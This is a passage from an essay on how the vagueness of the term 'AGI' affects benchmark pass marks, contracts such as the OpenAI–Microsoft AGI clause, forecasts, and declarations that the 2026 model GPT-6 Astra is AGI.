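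An average still needs weights, and it doesn't show whether the assistant is reliable enough for a particular job. Someone who wants a tax form filled in needs to know the 65 per cent figure. Applying the inclusion order to the success rates would need no weights or cut-offs, but it wouldn't rank the assistant against its rival, because the rival is better at reading labels and the assistant at planning routes.

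A graded score still depends on which cases are chosen, even when it is a success rate for one task. The assistant's 99.9 per cent success rate on bills might come from short café bills. If it gets only 60 per cent of long invoices right, and half of a wholesaler's bills are long invoices, its success rate for that wholesaler is about 80 per cent.

Results for GPT-6 Astra show how much the choice of pass mark can matter. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from an organisation that promotes research on the subject, lists seven benchmark scores for the model, most of which OpenAI reported itself. They range from 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench to 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. With the standard-harness score for ARC-AGI-3, Astra passes one of the seven at a pass mark of 90 per cent and three at 60 per cent. It passes six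 at 55 per cent, because three scores fall between 57 and 60 per cent. Each score is the share of different problems that Astra solved, so it is only a rough guide to how reliably the model would repeat any one task.

### When a vague word does harm

Most vague words cause little trouble because we seldom have to decide borderline cases. A tailor can say that tall customers need longer sleeves without deciding whether a man of 1.8 metres is tall. Similarly, a researcher can say that spam filters are not AGI, or that she hopes to build AGI one day, and be understood well enough. Toner sees vagueness as an advantage in the slang term "AGI-pilled", which describes someone who expects AI to become very good very soon and to matter enormously.

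The term "AGI" causes more trouble when something valuable depends on a borderline case. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes OpenAI's July 2019 announcement that it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Nearly any definition of AGI would have excluded OpenAI's systems at the time, so the companies could work together without choosing one. As the systems improved, a dispute became easier to imagine. In February 2026, the companies announced that their definition of AGI and the process for determining its arrival had not changed, but two months later they amended the agreement so that it no longer depended on either.

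Vagueness in a rule can be useful. The philosopher David Lanius argues that a vague ban on "drunk" driving can deter people the way random tests do, because a driver who can't tell where the line is has a reason to stay sober. A vague law against dangerous AI might similarly lead developers to leave a margin of safety. Vagueness works well when a law is meant to keep everyone far from the line, but badly in a contract whose two sides gain from opposite verdicts.

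In such cases, a panel of experts is no better than anyone else at deciding whether a system *is* AGI. But the philosopher Hrafn Asgeirsson argues that judges who are no better than anyone else at deciding whether something *is* drunk driving may still be better at deciding whether it *should count* as drunk driving, if they know more about the purpose of the law. Two companies could likewise ask a panel whether a system should count as AGI for their contract, but the panel would need to know what the companies wanted the clause to achieve.

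A forecast of AGI is hard to check if it doesn't define AGI. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, suggested in May 2026 that it might arrive around 2030, and then moved his estimate to 2028 or 2029. Readers who don't know which definition he is using can't tell how much of the change reflects faster progress. If the best system in 2029 is a borderline case, both Hassabis and his critics could claim they were right.

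A forecaster can keep the vagueness of "AGI" from obscuring her forecast by giving separate probabilities for a loose and a strict definition. Suppose she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that some system will match the median adult at most mental tasks by 2030, but only a 20 per cent chance that one will match the best specialist at every task. A single figure of 50 per cent for "AGI by 2030" would hide that difference. If her two probabilities were 80 and 75 per cent, the choice of definition would hardly affect her forecast.

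Declarations that AGI has arrived cause similar problems. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman of OpenAI spoke of "the AGI era" and said that, for him personally, "we're there". Neither specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, as the AGI Society notes, so no result could show that they were wrong.

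Some of the disagreement about Astra arises because people use "AGI" to mean different things, which is a separate problem from vagueness. "Child" can mean someone's offspring or a young person, and a speaker can say which she intends. But choosing the second meaning doesn't settle whether a particular teenager is still a child. Musser's article from that month, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Agüera y Arcas, who still thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better from far less reading. The two could agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because Agüera y Arcas cares about breadth and Bach about efficient learning. Asking each of them what he means would resolve that part of the dispute.

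People are less willing to drop a dispute over "AGI" than one over "tall", because calling a system AGI also praises it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares "AGI" to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called contested concepts, which rival groups each try to define in their own favour. Its example is the dispute over the "sparks" of AGI that researchers reported in GPT-4. Both sides largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

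Basing a declaration on a named test can avoid much of this trouble. The AI researcher Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. Someone could reasonably prefer a cut-off of seven or nine. But if Huang had said that Astra could do eight of the ten, other people could have checked. If they had found that it could do only seven, they could have reported that without deciding whether seven was enough.
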